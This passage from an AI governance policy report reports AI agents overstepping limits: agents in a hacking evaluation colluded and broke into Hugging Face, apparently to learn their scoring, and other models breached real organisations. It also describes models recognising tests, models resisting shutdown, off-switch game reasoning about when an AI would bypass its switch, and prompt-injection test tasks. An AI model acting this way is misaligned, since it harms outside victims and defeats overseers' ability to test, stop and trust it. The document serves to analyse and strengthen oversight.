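Amodei had argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should collectively slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and safeguards could catch up. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea and that Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". The frontier-company employees mentioned earlier had made a similar argument in their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*.

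A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff but reduces the danger only slightly, because its rivals continue. If all the companies slow down together, none loses its place, and the danger falls for everyone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this point in November when they called for shared safety standards that would not put more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". They also proposed a series of capability thresholds, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

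These executives have an obvious reason to favour rules that also bind their competitors, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. Enforcement is a more serious problem. An agreement among competitors to limit what they produce may break competition law, and a company that suspected another of cheating would have no right to inspect it. In his November essay, Amodei therefore called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, and others in the industry immediately attacked the proposal. Even a law binding every American company would not cover Chinese developers, so the estimate of half a year or somewhat more would still apply.

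### How governments answered

The US and Chinese governments have not taken up the call. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rejects regulation the Trump administration considers overly burdensome and rules out compulsory licences before new models are released, though it includes some national security measures. There is less evidence on China's position. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He was criticising the tone of the debate, and his remark does not show whether China would accept a limit that also bound the United States. The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI.

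*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government is exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office argues that no country can tackle the risks of AI alone. That is a good reason to seek a treaty, but no country will start if every government treats it as a reason not to go first. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence but opposed a ban on innovation.

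Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law without government support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members very rarely pass, because Parliament gives them little time. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, when MPs debate its principles, for 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described that debate as upcoming, so MPs had probably not discussed the bill.

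The American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their prospects in the next one are somewhat better. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But Democrats will have 56 of 100 Senate seats, most bills there need 60 votes, and President Trump could veto anything that passed. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" covering only AI that improves itself, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

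## Shared rules for building and testing AI

Testing rules give developers less reason to cheat than a ban does, because a developer whose model passes can keep using it. If the model fails, a strict rule works like a ban on that model, so the developer has as much reason to hide the result as to evade a ban.

An agreement on testing has to specify which models to test, usually with a compute threshold, and which dangers to look for, such as skill at hacking or making weapons. It also has to specify who runs the tests. Developers know their models best, but they have an incentive to find nothing wrong. In an independent audit, a body that the developer doesn't control checks its safety claims, but this avoids the problem only if the auditor gets enough time and access. The agreement must also set out what happens after a bad result, which could be a warning, a delay or an order to keep the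 model off the market. Governments have made the most progress on test methods and have agreed on very little about consequences.

### Three joint tests by government institutes

The best evidence on whether countries can test AI together comes from a network of government institutes founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. A year later, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

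In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test on Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's open-weight model. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they used three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including one of school maths problems. They wanted to compare testing methods and did not expect to learn anything new about the model's safety.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. Singapore's institute put up to 699 prompts per language to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked the grades.

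On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Both were usually slightly safer in English, and their results in other languages were no more than about 10 to 15% lower. But on privacy, both did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8% and 14%. The safeguards against trickery were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili they worked only about half the time for at least one model.

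The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group tested carelessness, for instance by asking the agent to publish a list of messages, one of which included a password.

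The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one 23%. The best result for any language was below the worst category result in the previous exercise. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safeguards that work in conversation may fail once a model has tools.

Some differences between languages may be due to chance. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is

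1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

The larger model passed 57% of the tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, only a slightly wider gap. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, also found that agents sometimes did less harm in Farsi because they couldn't get the translated tools to work. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable, so a model that passes today might fail after an update.

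### What differed between the institutes

Institutes that share a test can still disagree about its results. In the report on the third exercise, the larger model's pass rate in English is 57% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter, perhaps because the institutes treated unclear cases differently. Differences between national laws also caused problems. One prompt in the second exercise tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request involved no infringement there.

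Test settings can also affect results. The South Korean institute varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and saw no significant effect on how safely the larger model behaved. In separate hacking tests by the British, Australian and EU institutes, a higher temperature lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. Testers who use a single setting could therefore underestimate a dangerous ability.

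The AI judges caused larger disagreements. In the third exercise, one judge differed from the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. One common mistake was to pass an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders can't check every answer when there are many thousands, so a shared testing rule would have to specify how many they check.

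The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that no Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. Across all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running one. The records don't show whether those two countries wanted to.

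A country that can't run a test has to trust the country that does. Friendly governments may accept that, but the United States and China would probably each insist on testing the other's models. Each would then have to give its rival access to its best models before release, and the rival could use that access to copy them by distillation.

The institutes standardised much of the work. They shared translation rules, instructions for human graders and a method for calculating scores, and Singapore published the test questions from the second exercise with the software to run them. In July 2026 the network issued guidance on automated tests. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes this guidance as help for outside evaluators. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise of the whole network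 after the third, which the United States did not join. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) have continued on a smaller scale, testing whether agents leak data during routine work.

The exercises set no minimum score. The report on the second exercise named the two models but did not match them to their scores, and the report on the third identified models only by letters. As a result, the developer of the agent that passed 23% of its tasks didn't even get bad publicity. Anonymity may be reasonable while the methods are still unreliable, but a testing rule can't affect a developer's behaviour if nobody knows whose model failed.

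### How binding the rules are

The European Union has the strongest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. Developers who do not sign the code must show in some other way that they obey the law. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and give those evaluators adequate access. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The second exception could become important because few organisations are qualified to test a frontier model.

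The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

American states have gone less far. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but lets them choose their own tests. An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, requires an outsider to check a company's claims. California has also legislated on AI auditors, which is worthwhile because an auditor whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient.

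At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. Their one firm promise is to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

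The official's former committee, which reviews foreign investment in the United States, may accept a company's promises only if they are effective and can be verified, monitored and enforced. The accord does not meet these conditions. It could still be useful if the regular meetings produce a standard that Congress later makes compulsory, but the companies are not required to write a demanding one.

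In September, the United States and China agreed only to hold a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls super intelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, a week before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They would tell each other how they test, but this wouldn't commit either country to test a particular model, share the results or delay a release. Michael Kratsios,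 the White House science adviser, had already ruled out anything stronger, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who tests | Consequence of a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | The developer and usually outside evaluators | The Commission can order withdrawal or impose a fine |
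| California's 2025 law | Large frontier developers | The developer | None, unless the developer breaks its reporting duties |
| White House Accord | Nobody | The companies and their auditors | None |
| US-China dialogue | Nobody | Each country separately | Possibly a warning to the other country |
| Joint testing exercises | Nobody | Government institutes | An anonymous score in a report |

Even the weakest of these may have some value, because two governments that use similar tests will find it easier to agree later on which results are dangerous. Scher and colleagues' plan for reaching a treaty in stages also begins with communication and information sharing. But so far only the EU can act against a company because its model is dangerous.

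### Tests that broke into real systems

In 2026, some AI tests caused the kind of damage they were meant to prevent. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

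Anthropic had similar failures. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malware from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

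The incidents also led a US senator to open an investigation into OpenAI. Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests may have been sensible, but it meant that dangerous tests had stopped some of the independent checks that testing rules are supposed to guarantee.

A testing rule therefore has to cover how developers run tests as well as which ones they run. Before a hacking evaluation starts, someone outside the team that built it should confirm that the agents can't reach the internet. Someone should watch the agents during the test and be able to stop it, and the developer should have to warn anyone who may have suffered damage. OpenAI discovered the July attack nine days after it started, which suggests that monitoring was the weakest safeguard.

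Many proposals require companies to test a model before releasing it, but one of the models in the Anthropic incidents was for internal use. Rules that take effect at release come too late for a model that can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

Outside testing also creates a security risk. The EU's code says that evaluators may need the version of a model with the fewest safeguards to see what it can do. If every evaluator received such a version, the most dangerous models would be running in more places, some less secure than the developer's own data centres. The code tells evaluators to follow strict security rules, but these may not be enough, since OpenAI and Anthropic presumably had strict rules too.

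Testing AI in simulations reduces the danger. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show how the public version behaves, because its filters are on. The institute published them on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release Astra. No British law would have let the institute delay the release.

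### Models that recognise tests, and faulty tests

A simulation is informative only if the model behaves as it would in a real system. In the third joint exercise, one task required an agent to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. The agent did so, then advised the user to treat "such simulations responsibly and ethically". When tested in English, the larger model seemed to realise at least twice that it was in a simulation, and the smaller one at least five times.

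In that case, the model may have looked more dangerous than it was, because it thought the application was fake. The opposite error is worse for safety, because a model that suspects a test might behave well only until its developer releases it. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools, but realism contributed to what went wrong in July. A test connected to the real internet is hard for a model to recognise, but it does real damage when it fails.

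Rare behaviour is difficult to find even if the model never notices the tests. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in one run out of 1,000. The chance that 156 tests reveal this at least once is

1 − 0.999^156 ≈ 14%.

If an agent carried out an attack in one of every 1,000 tasks, evaluators would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. If the agent recognised nine tests out of ten and behaved well in those, they would need about 30,000. A company whose customers gave the agent a million tasks a day would see about 1,000 attacks daily. Passing a few hundred tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe for mass use.

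Tests can also contain mistakes. In the third exercise's hacking tasks, a keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues think the faults may have led them to underestimate the models, although a more capable model could have worked around the faults.

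Widely used tests have similar problems. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming skill, and found that the test rejected correct answers to at least 59.4% of the 138 problems checked. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The first fault understates models' abilities and the second overstates them, so the errors don't reliably favour caution. A developer that loses a product because of a bad score would look for such faults and challenge the result in court. Regulators would need to keep some tests secret, replace them often, and let outside experts check them.

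### Reaching developers who refuse to be tested

A rogue actor's secret data centre would be as hard to find and audit under a testing agreement as under a ban. But law-abiding developers would keep working, as under Plan A, so the secret project wouldn't automatically gain on them.

Governments can put pressure on developers that want customers. LaForge and Orr argued in October 2026 that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should open their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and compulsory tests before release. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal, which also includes shared testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on a plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

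Unlike the other international plans, this one could begin without American or Chinese consent. American and Chinese companies that wanted to sell in India and Europe would have to take the tests even if their own governments required none. The EU's AI Act already applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market. A larger group of countries would be harder to ignore, and could share the few people who know how to test frontier models.

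A developer might decide that the delay would cost it more than the customers are worth, especially if it earns most of its money at home. Governments might also give in first, because their own companies would lose access to the best models while competitors elsewhere kept it. The US government could pressure them too. Stan reports that it has asked the G20 countries not to govern AI.

Withholding market access does not affect a military project, because it has nothing to sell. It has little effect on open-weight models either. A country can ban companies from offering such a model, but people can still download it, and a developer that gives its model away may not mind losing the market.

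Open-weight models are the easiest to test. Anyone with enough chips can download one and examine it without asking the developer, and most of the models in the joint exercises were open-weight. In July, the UK AI Security Institute was able to compare Chinese models with American ones whether or not the developers had agreed to any rules. Evaluators should concentrate on what an open-weight model can do rather than on its safeguards, which users can remove by fine-tuning. But this testing happens after release, when nobody can recall the model.

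Tests of closed models can provide early warning. If Chinese open-weight models stay about half a year behind leading American models on hacking tasks, rogue actors will probably have access to a dangerous hacking skill about six months after evaluators find it in an American model. Software companies and hospitals could use that time to fix the weaknesses the model found. A warning is less useful when the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, because there may be no comparable weaknesses to fix.

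The American and Chinese governments have some reason to share such warnings, because neither wants criminals or terrorists to have dangerous AI abilities. In May, Bessent announced a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A joint list of abilities to watch for would reveal much less than access to each other's models, and would help against the small groups that bans and market rules don't easily reach.

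## Required shutdown controls and what they can stop

A test that finds a dangerous model is of little use unless somebody can stop the model. Engineers call a design fail-safe if it brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong. On most trains, for example, air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off. If a carriage breaks loose and tears the pipe, the pressure drops and the brakes come on, even if the driver hasn't noticed.

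Most proposed shutdown controls for AI work only if somebody sees the danger and uses them, like the emergency button on an escalator. A law can require developers to install these controls, but it is harder to ensure that someone will use them in time or that they will stop every copy of the model.

### The full-shutdown duty in SB 1047

California came close to requiring such a control in 2024. Its legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe in advance when it would do this, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. An independent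 auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B fall below that compute threshold, while Grok 4 is about five times above it. The cost condition would have weakened the law as computing became cheaper. At 40% efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. Once renting an H100 cost less than about $1.44 an hour, such a run would have cost under $100 million and fallen outside the law. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the cost condition.

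Owners of very large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off a customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped a developer that ignored the law but rented its hardware. The duty began at a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s (half as many if one counts lower-precision arithmetic). A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 could complete the same run in about 290 days, and its owner would not have been required to be able to stop it.

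### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model would in effect have banned them from releasing its weights. Limiting the requirement to copies under the developer's control avoided this.

Critics still feared that the bill would discourage open-weight releases, because its other duties went further. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a version someone else had modified, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer therefore had to consider what strangers might do after removing the model's safeguards. Supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which describes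 an earlier version of the bill, that a developer could release any model it had tested and reasonably judged to lack specific, highly hazardous capabilities.

The bill would have passed some responsibility on to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, by treating them as the developer of a new covered model. But people can remove safeguards for far less than that, so the original developer would have kept some legal risk. That seems reasonable for the most dangerous models, because no one can stop the weights from spreading after the developer releases them.

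### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that, instead of signing the bill, he enlisted experts to help the state.

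GPT-5 gives the first objection some support, because it rivalled Grok 4 with around a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. GPT-5 would have been right at the bill's threshold, and a slightly more efficient model could have fallen below it. The state agency could have lowered the threshold in response, but only from 2027.

The objection about use is weaker because a model can do harm before anyone has put it to use, as the break-ins during evaluations in 2026 showed. It still makes sense to regulate AI that screens job applicants more strictly than AI that suggests recipes. Newsom did not object to shutdown controls themselves, and he agreed with the bill's author that the state should act before a catastrophe.

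### Shutdown rules since the veto

In November 2026 Newsom endorsed a stronger shutdown power than the one in SB 1047, which he had vetoed. That bill left the decision to shut down mainly to the developer, although the state could have asked a court for an order. The new recommendations, which state agencies drew up with a panel of experts, would let officials order a shutdown themselves if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, large developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, so officials would learn sooner about a model they might need to stop.

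To order an emergency shutdown of an AI model, California would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. California doesn't have this power today, and its legislature would have to pass a law to create it.

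Members of Congress have proposed federal versions. Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, write that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, it could be months before any such bill becomes law. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that it is still unclear who would press the switch, what it would turn off, and when that would be justified.

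The European Union's AI Act already requires a stop function, but on a smaller scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas, where they could affect people's safety, rights or access to services. The person with the button normally works for the organisation using the system, so the button stops that organisation's system, not every copy of the underlying model. The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

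Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026).

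The main international commitments come from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. It does not require companies to be able to shut down a model that is already running. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

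| Rule or proposal | Who must be able to stop the AI | What they could stop | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Developers and owners of very large clusters | Training, and copies they control | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Developers, on state orders if necessary | A model that threatens imminent catastrophe | Need legislation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain developers | Their own systems | Introduced in July 2026 |
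| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The organisation using a high-risk system | That organisation's system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Seoul commitments | Nobody | No running model | Voluntary since 2024 |

### The off-switch game

These rules assume that the AI will let people stop it. In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. An AI can have a reason to resist even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when an AI would do better to leave its off switch alone.

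In the game, an AI aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether a particular action would help. It can act without consulting the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off.

Suppose the AI believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

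on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI waits, a perfectly informed human will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The AI therefore does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision tells it something it didn't know.

People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability h, waiting is worth

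0.6 × (1 − h) × 10 − 0.4 × h × 10 = 6 − 10h.

Waiting is better than acting at once only while h is below 0.4. More generally, if the AI thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is more than one half, waiting is better only while h is less than 1 − p, so the human must be wrong less often than the AI expects to be wrong by itself. An AI that is 90% sure will tolerate a human error rate of up to 10%, and one that is 99% sure will tolerate only 1%. If the AI is completely certain, even a very rare human mistake gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

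Sometimes an AI would be right to override its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. The danger is that an AI could be just as confident that it should stay on when it should in fact shut down.

In their own version, the human is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. The chance of a wrong decision about an action worth U, or −U, is

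1 / (1 + e^(U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. If β is 5, the human errs 12% of the time when U is 10 and 45% of the time when U is 1. This makes waiting safer for important decisions than a constant error rate would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers this assumption about human error typically unrealistic, along with the bell-shaped distribution the original paper uses for the AI's beliefs. It works out what the AI should do for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

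Developers can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness grows when the AI has more actions to choose from, as a general-purpose agent does.

The game also makes several assumptions that don't hold for real systems, most importantly that the AI's goal is to do what is best for the human. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and nobody can yet confirm that a model has learned to pursue people's interests rather than the reward. If it pursues only the reward, a human's decision to switch it off gives it no reason to stop.

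The game also has only one decision and one well-placed human, whereas a real agent may take thousands of steps before anyone checks on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the game is also limited because the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. If the AI could learn more in some other way, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself.

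Human error may also increase as AI improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* cites research showing that people trust an automated system more when it is accurate, and that the more they trust it, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. In the game's terms, h would rise with p, just when the AI will tolerate fewer mistakes.

### The cost of stopping a system people rely on

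Suddenly shutting down an AI model could cause harm if it helps run something like a hospital or a power grid. The operator of such a model needs a fallback, such as an older model or trained staff who can take over.

In 2026 the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models, fearing that hackers could use them as weapons. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everybody. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that British customers lost access without warning. The case shows that a government can stop a model that runs in its developer's data centres, even without a special law, but that the order may also cut off users it didn't target.

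Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown switch used too aggressively, or without clear standards, could itself cause economic harm. Small companies are most at risk because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

Such decisions will be controversial because a shutdown can be worthwhile even when the model is probably safe. Suppose a shutdown costs $1 billion and would prevent a $200 billion catastrophe if the model is dangerous. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 200. But an official who always acted at that level of risk would shut down about 199 safe models for every dangerous one, and would probably lose the power to act long before the real emergency. Cheaper measures, such as slowing the model down or cutting its internet access, would make it easier to act early.

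SB 1047's instruction to consider critical infrastructure was sensible for this reason, but it could also have given a developer an excuse to delay a shutdown. That excuse becomes stronger as more customers depend on a model. Regular practice shutdowns would show which services had no fallback and might prompt their operators to arrange one.

### Chips that stop without a new licence

Aguirre's proposed licensed chips would be closer to a fail-safe than an off switch is. A regulator would send each chip a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of computing. The chip would verify the signature with a built-in key, count down as it worked, and stop at zero unless a new licence had arrived. An owner can block a remote shutdown signal by unplugging the network cable, but disconnecting a licensed chip from the network would only keep it from receiving its next licence. A regulator can use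 location checks to detect that a chip has moved, whereas an expired licence would stop the chip wherever it was.

Shorter chip licences limit how much computing a government can do after leaving a treaty, but they make outages more disruptive. A government with 100,000 H100s that left the day after renewing its monthly licences could still complete a training run of about 10^26 FLOP, 100 times larger than the MIRI draft allows. Keeping the run below the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require licences that expire about every seven hours. A fault that kept the licensing system offline for a day would then stop every chip that depended on it.

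An attacker might cause such a failure deliberately by blocking the licensing servers, which could shut down data centres in many countries at once. A thief who stole the signing key could instead issue unlimited licences to a forbidden project. Backup servers would help against blocking, but each one that held a copy of the key would be another place to steal it from.

Governments could abuse the system too. If the United States alone issued licences, it could switch off another country's AI industry during a trade dispute. Sharing the power doesn't entirely solve this. If American and Chinese officials both had to sign every licence, either government could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign, as with the mutual switches suggested alongside the MIRI draft. If one signature were enough, each government could keep its own chips running even if the other objected. An international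 body might reduce the risk of abuse, but only if governments trusted it.

Licensing would first bind buyers of new foreign chips, because existing chips and those a country makes for itself could escape it. It would bind the countries that make the chips only if they agreed.

### The Trump-Xi understanding on military AI

Another safeguard requires human approval before an AI can act, much as the AI in the off-switch game waits for a human's decision. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed applying this to military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

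VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese government's news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough (*US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*...).

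In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That understanding was narrower but firmer than the 2026 one, which would cover far more kinds of military action and is therefore harder to define and check.

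Satellites and inspectors would be little help in checking compliance, because a missile looks the same whether an officer or a computer chose to launch it, and neither army is likely to show the other its command software. Even an honest government might follow the wording of a commitment without achieving its purpose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision but would catch few mistakes.

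The understanding may still have some use. It gives officers in both countries a reason to object to a fully automatic system, and it gives diplomats a starting point for a written agreement.
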